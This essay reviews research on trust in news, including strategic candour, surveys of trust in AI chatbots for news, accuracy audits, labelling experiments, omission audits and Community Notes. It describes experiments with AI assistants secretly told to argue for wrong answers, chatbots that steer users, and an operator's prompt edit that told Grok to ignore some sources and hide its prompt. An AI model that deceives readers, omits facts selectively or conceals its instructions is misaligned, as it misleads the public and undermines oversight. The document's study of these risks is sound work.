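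The pressure to follow the advice eases when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict, or when people can refuse without the adviser seeing it. It is much less of a problem in news, because readers can ignore an editorial without its writer seeing and needn't worry about causing offence. But the pressure can mislead anyone who measures trust by whether people follow advice. A doctor who discloses a conflict might see more patients join her trial and conclude that her honesty had won their trust, when they in fact trusted her less.

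Participants in Kerr and colleagues' nuclear experiment also relied on a text without trusting it, but for a different reason. They didn't know who had written the text and had nobody to offend. The persuasive text seems to have influenced them because they had read more arguments for the power station than against it, and readers who distrust a text still don't know the facts it leaves out.

### Candour as a tactic

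If candour earns trust, a dishonest source has a reason to imitate it. The car seller could point out a scratched door to seem frank while saying nothing about the breakdowns.

A seller's admission of a minor fault should reassure a buyer less if more sellers use such admissions to hide serious faults. Suppose that 100 sellers each have a car with a minor fault, and 40 of them are also hiding a serious one. The 60 with nothing worse to hide all admit the minor fault. Of the other 40, ten admit it to appear honest and 30 admit nothing. A buyer who hears a seller admit the minor fault should lower her suspicion that he is hiding a serious one from 40 per cent to 14 per cent, because only ten of the 70 sellers who admit the minor fault are hiding a serious one. If all 40 admitted the minor fault, her suspicion should stay at 40 per cent. Admitting a serious fault is better evidence of honesty,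 because the seller is likely to lose sales by doing so.

Admitting an unfavourable result can also make a partial set of results look complete. Suppose a source ran five tests, of which only two were favourable, and shows those two and one unfavourable result. A reader who thinks there were only three tests should put the chance that the product is good at 0.70. If she knew about all five, she should put it at 0.30.

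Some evidence suggests that people accept signs of candour uncritically. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that disclosing a conflict of interest made readers trust a blogger's expertise more and find the blogger more persuasive. These effects weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure, which suggests that they otherwise took it as a sign of professionalism without considering what it implied. O'Keefe's results for advertising also support this view, because advertisers choose which drawback to mention and can pick one that hardly matters.

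People also find it hard to tell complete information from incomplete. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35 per cent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61 per cent of that group felt that key information was missing. Yet participants ranked a message that gave benefits and harms in absolute terms as no more trustworthy than one that gave only the relative benefit. A vaccine that cuts infections from 20 in 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000, for instance, reduces the risk by 95 per cent in relative terms, which sounds far more impressive than the equally accurate absolute reduction of 1.9 percentage points.

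Koetke (2024) reports experiments in which people trusted scientists more, and were more likely to believe their research, when the scientists were described as intellectually humble, meaning willing to admit the limits of what they know. Participants were responding to the description, so a scientist who only seemed humble might benefit in the same way.

None of these experiments had a source admit a small fault while hiding a large one. To test this, researchers could have some sellers admit only a scratched door, others admit the car's breakdowns and others admit nothing, then ask buyers how much they trust each seller and how likely he is to be hiding a serious fault. If buyers trusted the seller who admitted only the scratch as much as the one who admitted the breakdowns, admitting small faults to hide large ones would be an effective tactic. The researchers could then reveal the breakdowns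 and see whether buyers punish the seller who admitted only the scratch more than the one who admitted nothing.

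## How far people now trust AI systems for news

A chatbot's answer to a question about the news leaves out some facts, so anyone who relies on it depends on its completeness as well as its accuracy. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, describes a small but growing share of the public getting news from chatbots. The report draws on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based.

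The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, though only 1 per cent of people call them their main source. Twenty per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trust most news. The 37 per cent figure is the lowest since tracking began in 2015.

The other 80 per cent don't all distrust chatbots. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy. Someone who has never asked a chatbot about the news may have no opinion, but she is counted in the 80 per cent along with people who think chatbots make things up.

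Trust also varies a great deal between countries. In the UK, only 6 per cent of people trust chatbots for news and 4 per cent get news from them each week, according to Press Gazette. Both trust and use are relatively high in Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa.

The American Press Institute asked Americans aged 13 and over how much confidence they had in four sources of news. They had the most confidence in local news, followed by national news, then influencers and independent creators, and the least in AI chatbots. Few people had a great deal of confidence in any of them. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be confident in local news (25 against 14 per cent) and national news (22 against 9 per cent), but confidence in chatbots didn't differ significantly between the parties. Americans may not yet see chatbots as belonging to one side, or confidence may be so low in both parties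 that there is little room for a gap.

### Why users trust chatbots more

The Digital News Report found that 44 per cent of people who use chatbots for news trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of people who don't. The American Press Institute similarly found that, among people who use each source, confidence in chatbots comes close to confidence in the other three sources.

The survey responses don't necessarily mean that people come to trust chatbots by using them. The table shows how 1,000 typical respondents would divide if 100 of them used chatbots for news each week.

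| | Trust news from chatbots | Don't say they trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 44 | 56 |
| Don't use them for news | 153 | 747 |

Of the 197 people who trust chatbots for news, 22 per cent regularly use them for it, compared with 7 per cent of everyone else. This difference could arise even if using a chatbot never changed anyone's mind, as long as people who already trusted chatbots were about three times as likely to use them. More than three quarters of those who trust chatbots for news therefore have little recent experience of using them for it.

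People who give up on chatbots make the comparison harder still. Someone who tried one for news, found a mistake and stopped now counts as a non-user. The remaining users are those who weren't disappointed, so they could be more trusting than non-users even if trying a chatbot lowered trust on average. Overlooking the people who stopped would be selection neglect.

Users also tend to be younger and more interested in news than non-users, which might explain some of their extra trust. Seventeen per cent of people aged 18 to 24 use chatbots for news, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest group, and self-described "news lovers" use them more than twice as often as casual readers do.

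In countries where more people trust chatbots for news, more people also tend to use them. Differences in trust account statistically for 81 per cent of the differences in use, a much stronger link than for social media. The Reuters Institute's explanation is that people choose to ask a chatbot about the news but often come across news on social media by accident. If so, trust leads to use rather than the reverse. Dissatisfaction with other sources may also matter. Users in places with little press freedom, such as Turkey, or little trust in news, such as Hungary, are especially likely to ask chatbots whether a source is reliable.

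Using chatbots may still build trust in them. The Decoder warns that chatbots tend to confirm what users already believe. If people judge a source by how well it matches their own impressions, as in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, a chatbot that agrees with them could gain trust with every conversation even if it isn't accurate. To test whether use builds trust, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people access to a chatbot and compare their trust with that of people who didn't get access.

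### Convenience before reliability

Simon's article summarises the Generative AI and News Report 2026, a separate Reuters Institute survey of nine countries that he co-wrote. Among people who had used AI for news, 72 per cent trusted it. Trust was similar among those who had used it for factual questions (75 per cent) or advice (76 per cent).

These figures are much higher than the 44 per cent in the Digital News Report. The two surveys covered different countries, and respondents may have had different things in mind. Simon's figures measure trust in answers that people had sought for a particular purpose, while the Digital News Report's figure measures trust in news from chatbots generally. Someone might be wary of chatbots as a source and still believe an answer they have just read.

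Only 21 per cent of people said they used AI because it gave them more reliable information than other sources. More said they used it because it gave faster and easier answers (64 per cent) or because they could interact with it in ordinary language (56 per cent). In the previous week, 57 per cent had seen an AI answer in a search engine, many of them without looking for one. People can therefore rely on AI for information without having decided that it deserves their trust, so growing use is weak evidence of growing trust.

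Opening the original article is one of the few ways to see what a summary has left out. Across 27 markets, only 4 per cent of people told the Digital News Report that they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media. The 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom don't use chatbots for news, so it doesn't show how often chatbot users click through. Chatbot users who do click are more likely than users of search engines or social media to be verifying facts (44 per cent) or checking the source (43 per cent).

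### How accurate the assistants were

Whether this trust is warranted depends on how reliable the answers are. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published an audit called *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Thirty-one per cent had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20 per cent had serious problems with accuracy.

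The audit's closest category to omission was insufficient context, which was a significant problem in about one in seven answers. Auditors can't tell from that overall rate whether the assistants were disclosing facts selectively. They would have to compare similar stories in which the inconvenient fact hurts opposite sides, and see whether an assistant leaves it out more often when it hurts one particular side.

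The graders also worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for an audience, which might have made them strict. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the results are a better guide to what readers were getting in 2025 than to what they get now.

The 45 per cent of answers with significant problems can't be compared directly with the 44 per cent of users who trust chatbots, because one figure counts answers and the other counts people. A user might also reasonably trust an assistant for the outline of a story but doubt its citations. A survey could make the two figures comparable by asking people how many answers in 100 they expect to have significant problems. By the auditors' standards, someone who said 10 in 2025 would have been too trusting, and someone who said 80 too suspicious.

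### True news with an AI label

Experiments can show how people respond to AI when the text stays the same. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes several that put labels on news. In one, participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate than human-written ones, even when the headlines were correct. In another, the label "AI-generated" made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written it. That experiment's researchers think readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

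In an experiment with full articles, readers trusted those with an AI label less but still judged them accurate and fair. Their lower trust therefore didn't come from errors or slant they had found in the text. Trust fell less when the article came with a list of its sources. People responded similarly to the aid worker whom they considered honest and expert but still found less credible.

As with corrections by journalists, some of this distrust may be reasonable. Readers know that AI systems sometimes invent things, and they often can't check a headline themselves.

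Prajod and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation would help. They used ChatGPT to rewrite political and lifestyle articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN, and presented the results as the work of an invented news outlet. Forty participants each read four articles per session over three sessions. The articles in the first session carried no notice about AI. Later articles could carry either a single line, such as a statement that the article was largely AI-generated, or a paragraph with a list of what the AI tool had done, a statement that human editors had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

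The detailed notice lowered participants' trust ratings and made them less willing to subscribe. With the one-line notice, trust and willingness to subscribe were about the same as with no notice. Participants could also spend tokens to see an article's source, and they did so more often after a one-line notice than after no notice, and most often after a detailed one. About two thirds nevertheless said they preferred the detailed notice.

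The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line notice, and the headline experiments found that even a brief label can do harm. Besides giving more detail, the detailed notice invited readers to report errors, which may have suggested that there were errors to find. The tokens are also an uncertain measure of suspicion, because participants said in interviews that they checked sources mainly out of interest in the topic and only secondarily because they doubted the article.

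The experiment can't show whether readers suspected omissions, because it didn't ask them whether the articles told the whole story. The full questionnaire includes that question and one about separating facts from opinions. Because the articles were short, Prajod and colleagues dropped both and asked only whether the reporting was fair, unbiased and accurate.

### An assistant that chooses what to show

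In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) studied people's trust in a system that shows its advice only when it predicts the advice will help, whichever answer the advice supports. They call this selective disclosure, but it is more benign than hiding inconvenient facts.

A source can sometimes leave people better informed by saying less. The value of showing someone a suggestion is how much it reduces her chance of making a mistake. If people misjudge a certain email 30 per cent of the time on their own and 20 per cent of the time with a suggestion, the suggestion's value is 10 percentage points. If a suggestion would mislead more people than it helped, its value would be negative and the system should withhold it. Giacchetta and colleagues tested this rule on earlier data about people sorting fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. Showing a suggestion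 for every email lowered accuracy from about 79 to 76 per cent, while showing only the most useful ones raised it to about 81 per cent.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 545 people. Each person classified either 20 emails or 20 distorted images. Some participants decided when to ask for a suggestion, while for others the system decided when to give one. The limit was either 6 or 14 suggestions for the 20 items. When the system withheld a suggestion, it displayed a message that no assistance was required, so participants knew each time this happened. At the end, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

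| Who chose, and the limit on suggestions | Trust, images | Trust, emails |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, up to 6 | 2.67 | 3.40 |
| The participant, up to 14 | 3.12 | 3.23 |
| The system, up to 6 | 2.98 | 2.95 |
| The system, up to 14 | 3.14 | 3.15 |

In the image experiment, people trusted the system more when the limit on suggestions was higher (an average of 3.13, against 2.83). This is weak evidence that people distrust a system that holds back, because most of the increase came from participants who chose when to ask, and they used only about six suggestions on average even when allowed 14. When the system chose, the higher limit raised trust by only 0.16 points. In the email experiment, the limit made no clear difference overall.

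Who chose what to show made more difference with emails. People trusted the system less when it chose (3.04 against 3.32), mainly when the limit was low. They also followed 85 per cent of its suggestions, down from 96 per cent. This lowered their accuracy, because about 94 per cent of the email suggestions in that comparison were correct. If participants had followed every suggestion the system chose to show them, their accuracy would have been 85 per cent instead of 82.

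These participants relied too little on good advice, but not necessarily because they suspected the system of hiding something. People who ask for advice are usually unsure, so they have more reason to follow it than people who receive it unasked and may already have made up their minds. Giacchetta and colleagues point out that people also tend to prefer things they have chosen for themselves.

### Assistants that are always wrong

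False statements should be easier to catch than omissions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people stop relying on an AI assistant that keeps making false statements. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer.

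In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student, and the table shows how often students adopted its answer.

| Last question | Learned the correct answers? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
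|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the correct answers were about as likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. Students who did learn the answers became much more cautious. On a question they were unsure about, 61 per cent still switched to the assistant's answer, but Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

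Schulz and colleagues found a similar pattern with alien news stations. News readers are mostly in the position of the students who never learned the answers.

The experiments also provide some evidence on whether using an assistant builds trust in it. When students were unsure about the last question and never learned the answers, the assistant was no more persuasive in later conversations than in earlier ones. Their reliance on it started high and stayed high. Familiarity alone did not seem to make them rely on the assistant more, though five short conversations are a poor substitute for months of use.

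Students did resist some of the falsehoods. In early conversations about questions they felt sure of, an assistant that disagreed with them changed their minds 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. There was a gap even when students never learned the answers. But they didn't trust the assistant less later because of the claims they had rejected. People may respond to omissions in a similar way. A reader might notice that a chatbot left out a fact she knows, add it herself and still assume that its other answers are complete.

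Students' ratings of the assistants also didn't match how they used them. Students who never learned the answers rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), yet they followed both equally often on the last question. So people who report low trust in surveys may still rely on a chatbot's answers.

A further experiment had 386 participants, recruited online. Some of them took the AI assistant's place and argued for assigned answers. The AI assistant persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the human advisers. Nobody told the participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 per cent of those who talked to the AI assistant guessed correctly.

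Much of the AI assistant's success probably came from its arguments. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. In the experiment with questions that students were sure about, 17 per cent changed their answer when a one-sentence hint from an AI assistant contradicted them, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation. These changes of answer may therefore not reflect trust alone, since a student who is persuaded by a false explanation may have tried to check it and failed.

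### What people distrust

The surveys give more evidence of how many people distrust chatbots than of why they do. The American Press Institute came closest to separating the reasons, by asking which sources were best at particular things. Ten per cent of people chose chatbots as best at providing useful information, compared with 41 per cent for local news. Thirteen per cent of those who paid for news, and 8 per cent of those who didn't, thought chatbots were best at getting the facts right. These answers suggest doubts about accuracy, but they rank chatbots against other sources. Someone could think that local reporters are better at checking facts without believing that chatbots often get them wrong.

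The institute also asked which sources treat all sides fairly. That question is about slant and doesn't quite cover omission, because a source can give both sides equal space and still leave out the fact that would settle the matter. None of the figures above shows how many people think chatbots leave out important information. Kohring and Matthes's questionnaire already includes a statement that would measure this, about whether readers get all the important information on a topic.

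A little evidence suggests that people's trust in an AI system depends partly on which company makes it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that trust was concentrated among major brands, with ChatGPT ahead of the others. This may reflect what people think of the companies, but it may also reflect familiarity, since ChatGPT was the most widely used system and people are unlikely to trust one they have never heard of.

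Jones and colleagues asked people to explain an assistant's mistakes. Students who had learned the correct answers knew that the always-wrong assistant made many of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the chance that these were honest errors at 5.7 and the chance that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. The second explanation was true, but the students couldn't tell the two apart. Users in Shi and colleagues' study also often didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them. People may be unable to judge a chatbot's aims separately from its competence until someone reveals those aims, as Smith and colleagues' labels did.

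## Whether a reliably truthful AI news source could earn public trust

People's low trust in AI news may partly reflect how often AI systems have got the news wrong. A better system might rarely make mistakes, and some researchers hope this would give people good reason to believe it. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early expression of this hope, argued that AI systems could meet higher standards of truthfulness than people do, partly because it is cheaper to monitor a program than a person. If AI systems consistently showed that they were reliable, public debate and democratic decisions might improve.

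Applied to news, the argument has four premises:

1. The source is accurate and selects its facts fairly.
2. The public can observe this.
3. People give the source credit for what they observe.
4. That credit outweighs their suspicion of whoever runs it.

### A truthful system can still leave things out

Evans and colleagues distinguished broad from narrow truthfulness. A broadly truthful system avoids lying, doesn't use true statements to mislead, and is clear, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. They wanted AI systems to behave this way but thought the idea too vague to enforce. They therefore proposed the narrower standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

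A checker can apply the narrow standard without knowing what a system believes, why it said something or how anyone reacted. But the standard almost never requires a system to reveal anything, so a news source could meet it while disclosing selectively. Evans and colleagues recognise that a system could be perfectly truthful by saying nothing, and want developers to make systems forthcoming as well. Ideally, a system would state anything true if someone asked about it. But a reader who doesn't know that a fact is missing wouldn't know to ask about it.

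Researchers have since begun to measure omission by AI systems directly. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) counts it as bias when a model leaves out a perspective, group or framing relevant to the answer, and notes that earlier tests of language models hadn't made omission their main measure. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined how news summaries from 27 models framed events through emphasis and omission. The models' summaries often contained more framing than human-written ones, especially on science and public health. The study doesn't show political slant because it measured whether a summary framed events, not which side the framing helped.

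Some selection has nothing to do with politics. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that AI summaries matched the beginning of a text slightly better than the middle or end. This favours material because of its position rather than its conclusion, but if the original articles tend to put one side's case first, the summaries will favour that side too. Newer models may do better on both measures, but even if a system never says anything false, separate evidence is needed that it selects fairly.

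### Checking what isn't on the page

Anyone can check a source's accuracy one statement at a time. If a checker picks 50 of its statements at random and finds them all true, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 6 per cent of its statements are false. She can't check completeness this way, because she has no list of omissions to sample from. She would have to find out what the source could have reported, then judge which of those facts would have changed readers' conclusions.

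*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing news previews, which are short enough to compare with the full article. A preview misleads by omission if reading the article would correct the impression the preview gives. The full article serves the same purpose as the teacher who gave complete information in the experiments with children. However, the comparison can't detect facts that the article also omits.

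The operator of an AI source could help by publishing its selection rule. This is easier for an AI system than for a newspaper, because part of the rule is already written down in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Readers can sometimes correct for a rule they know exactly, as people did in the experiment with red and blue balls. But an instruction to include "the most important facts" is too vague for them to do this.

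A system prompt also leaves out whatever a model learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research finding that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows censorship-like behaviour in several languages and passes it on to other models trained to imitate it. This suggests the behaviour comes from the model itself and not just from a filter added on top. An operator could publish every instruction it gives such a model without revealing what the model avoids.

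Outside auditors could learn more if they could see the material a source had but didn't use. Suppose they find 100 stories in which the source had a fact awkward for the left and 100 in which it had one awkward for the right. If it omitted 30 of the facts awkward for the left and 15 of those awkward for the right, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. With only 20 stories on each side, omissions at the same rates (six and three) would be weak evidence of bias.

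Auditors can also give a program the same story with the parties reversed and see whether it omits the same facts, which they can't do with a reporter. This comes close to the earlier test for telling selective disclosure from ordinary editing. But the auditors must be sure they are testing the version the public uses.

People can check a news source's forecasts without seeing the material it left out. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Scoring the source's own forecasts would show whether it understands events, but it might forecast well using facts it keeps from its readers.

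Scoring the readers' predictions would be more revealing. Suppose a source reports that struggling factories have new orders but leaves out their debts. Its readers put the chance that each factory will close at 30 per cent, while people who know about the debts put it at 70 per cent. If six in ten factories close, the average squared error is 0.33 for the readers and 0.25 for the better-informed group. The difference measures how much the missing facts mattered. Someone other than the source would have to choose the questions, and many political disagreements never produce an outcome to score.

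### Ratings from people who usually disagree

The social network X uses its readers as checkers. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. This is useful for finding omissions because volunteers may know facts that a post leaves out. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

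The basic model, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set it out, predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of opinion. When both are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. The decision to publish depends on i_n, so a note doesn't gain from having many supporters on one side.

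Suppose the baseline is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous. Eight in ten raters are on the right, at +1, and the rest are on the left, at −1.

| | Appeal regardless of viewpoint | Note's position | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that both sides like | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Note that the right loves | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

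A simple average would favour the partisan note, while the Community Notes model favours the one with broader appeal.

Andreou and Sirivianos fitted this model to about 213 million ratings and found that raters divided along two lines of opinion. The main division was between left and right, and the researchers interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that divided raters least along the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, people who distrust institutions would be among the hardest for an AI news source to win over, and approval from both left and right might not reassure them.

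The system has other weaknesses as a check on omissions. A small minority of raters submit most of the ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) adds that raters rarely agree on notes about contentious political issues, which can keep even a clearly correct note from appearing. Notes about an omission that helps one side are likely to face the same problem.

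Community Notes has produced encouraging evidence about AI. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI system on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes, all labelled as AI-written, with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked a larger share of the AI notes as helpful, and they tended to describe those notes as more neutral and better sourced. In laboratory studies, by contrast, AI labels usually lowered trust in news.

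The advantage varied with raters' politics. In one of Li and Bakker's statistical models, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes, on a scale from 0 to 1, among both centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. X also published a smaller share of the AI notes (13 per cent, against 18 per cent of the human notes). That comparison is unfair to the AI system because it could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes therefore tended to arrive later and receive fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

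*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers have helped increase the number of notes shown publicly by 86 per cent, while human volunteers still decide which notes appear. The volunteers judged whether individual notes were helpful, not whether they trusted an AI source. The results suggest that people with opposing politics can value the same AI-written text when other people can veto it. They are weaker evidence about an AI system that publishes news on its own authority.

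### Asking the system what it omitted

Readers could also question an AI source about its own reports. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification and suggest questions such as "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" A system that never says anything false, but praises a drug without mentioning its side effects, would have to answer yes or decline to answer. Since a system whose statement was not misleading could answer no, readers should be as wary of a refusal as buyers should be of a silent seller. Repeated questions could draw more complete information from a narrowly truthful system.

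The method depends on the system answering truthfully about itself and being able to identify what it omitted. A model that favours the opening of an article may be unable to report that it does. The method also depends on readers asking, and few people even click through from a chatbot to its sources.

An operator could publish a list of omissions with each story instead of relying on readers to find them. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a tool that compares progressive and conservative framings of the same events and lists what both leave out. In a set of reports about Kashmir, for example, neither framing covered independent verification of the casualty figures. The tool was tested on only 15 cases, and because an AI system writes the list, readers still depend on AI to find the gaps.

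### Whether people credit a good record

Even if auditors or raters establish that a source is reliable, people might ignore the result. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when they learn how good an AI adviser is. Its 545 American participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. After guessing who was telling the truth in five transcripts, participants saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. They could win $3 if their final guess for a randomly chosen transcript was correct.

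The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI adviser was right in one, two or three cases out of five. Only some participants knew how many the adviser had got right. The table shows how often participants switched and how much their accuracy changed.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, record hidden | Switched, record shown | Change in accuracy, record hidden | Change in accuracy, record shown |
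|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

Participants who learned that an adviser was poor relied on it less and avoided the harm it would have done. Learning that an adviser was good made no clear difference. Participants already expected the AI adviser to be right about three times in five, so they learned nothing new from the best adviser's record. No adviser in the experiment was better than people expected, but a reliable AI news source would exceed expectations, at least among the many people who don't trust chatbots for news. The experiment therefore can't show whether a good record would earn their trust.

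The results also suggest that people can know an adviser's record and still give it too little weight. Participants paired with the best adviser were right about 37 per cent of the time on their own. They could have reached 60 per cent by always following the adviser, but those who knew its record reached only 46. One likely reason is overconfidence, because on average they thought their own guesses had about a 60 per cent chance of being right. News readers who overrate their own judgement might see no reason to defer to a source with a better record than theirs.

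Bhattacharya and colleagues told people the track record, whereas Jones and colleagues let people watch it build up in an experiment comparing AI assistants with human advisers. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. An AI assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 90 per cent of people in the fifth, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

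So a visible record can greatly affect how much people rely on AI. But much of the gap arose because the less accurate assistant lost trust, rather than because the accurate one gained it. In the first conversation, before they had any record, AI assistants persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with them. A fairer comparison, adjusted for how often the assistants were arguing for the truth, showed persuasion rising from 74 to 90 per cent. Because participants were so willing to believe the AI assistant from the start, the experiment can't show how a good record affects people who start out distrustful.

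An honest record would also include the source's mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people who saw an adviser make errors trusted that adviser less and were less likely to want to use them again. A source that publishes its error rate may earn less trust than a rival that makes more errors but doesn't report them.

### Operators who have interfered

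Even an AI source with an excellent record has someone in charge of it. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), the line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This was selective disclosure because the instruction excluded sources for what they concluded, regardless of their accuracy.

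Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone. He said xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it.

The episode offers some support for publishing selection rules. Windows Central quotes Babuschkin as saying that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do, and users did notice the change. But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

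Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* discusses a later episode in which Grok spent several hours bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. It also reports that the chatbot had often contradicted Musk's political opinions, so xAI doesn't seem to have controlled Grok's answers consistently. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions again, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some users saw this as another attempt to move Grok to the right.

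Governments can influence AI systems too. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) summarises a study by Pan and Xu, who put 145 political questions to nine Chinese and non-Chinese models. They compared refusal rates, answer lengths and rates of completely inaccurate answers, and attributed the gap between the Chinese and non-Chinese models to Chinese regulation.

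The newer study examines models that handle images as well as text and finds a move from refusing to reframing. A reframed answer is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks like any other answer, so reframing will probably damage trust in an operator less.

Readers may also misjudge how a source chooses what to withhold. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused requests for help with collective action much more often than requests to express a political position. This held even when the action was lawful, peaceful and in support of the government. A reader who expected only a pro-government slant would miss this pattern.

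Not every refusal is censorship, however. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, when they were asked in Russian about political figures. But its count of refusals included some answers in which a model said it didn't know the person.

These cases make it reasonable to suspect that an operator might interfere, and a long record of good reporting may do little to reduce that suspicion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an operator steers its source on sensitive subjects, such as the operator's own business. A thousand complete reports about sport and the weather shouldn't lower that estimate, because an operator who steers only the sensitive reports would leave those complete too.

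She would learn more from audits of sensitive reports. If each audit has an even chance of catching an operator who steers the reporting, four clean audits in a row should lower her suspicion from 20 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. But operators can change a system's instructions overnight, so audits would have to continue for her suspicion to stay that low.

### A trusted source is worth capturing

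The more people believe a source without checking, the more someone gains by controlling it. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests might capture the institutions that judge whether AI systems are truthful and use them for propaganda or censorship. They also feared that an official arbiter of truth could accidentally stop public opinion from changing. They therefore preferred rules that prevent egregious falsehoods but leave AI systems free to propose unconventional views.

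In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, an AI assistant that had been right four times in a row sometimes then argued for a false answer to a question the participant was unsure about. It persuaded 96 per cent of those participants, while an assistant that had been right only half the time persuaded 71 per cent. The groups were small, at just over 20 people each, but the result suggests that a record of truthful answers can make a later falsehood more persuasive, and a later omission would be even harder to catch.

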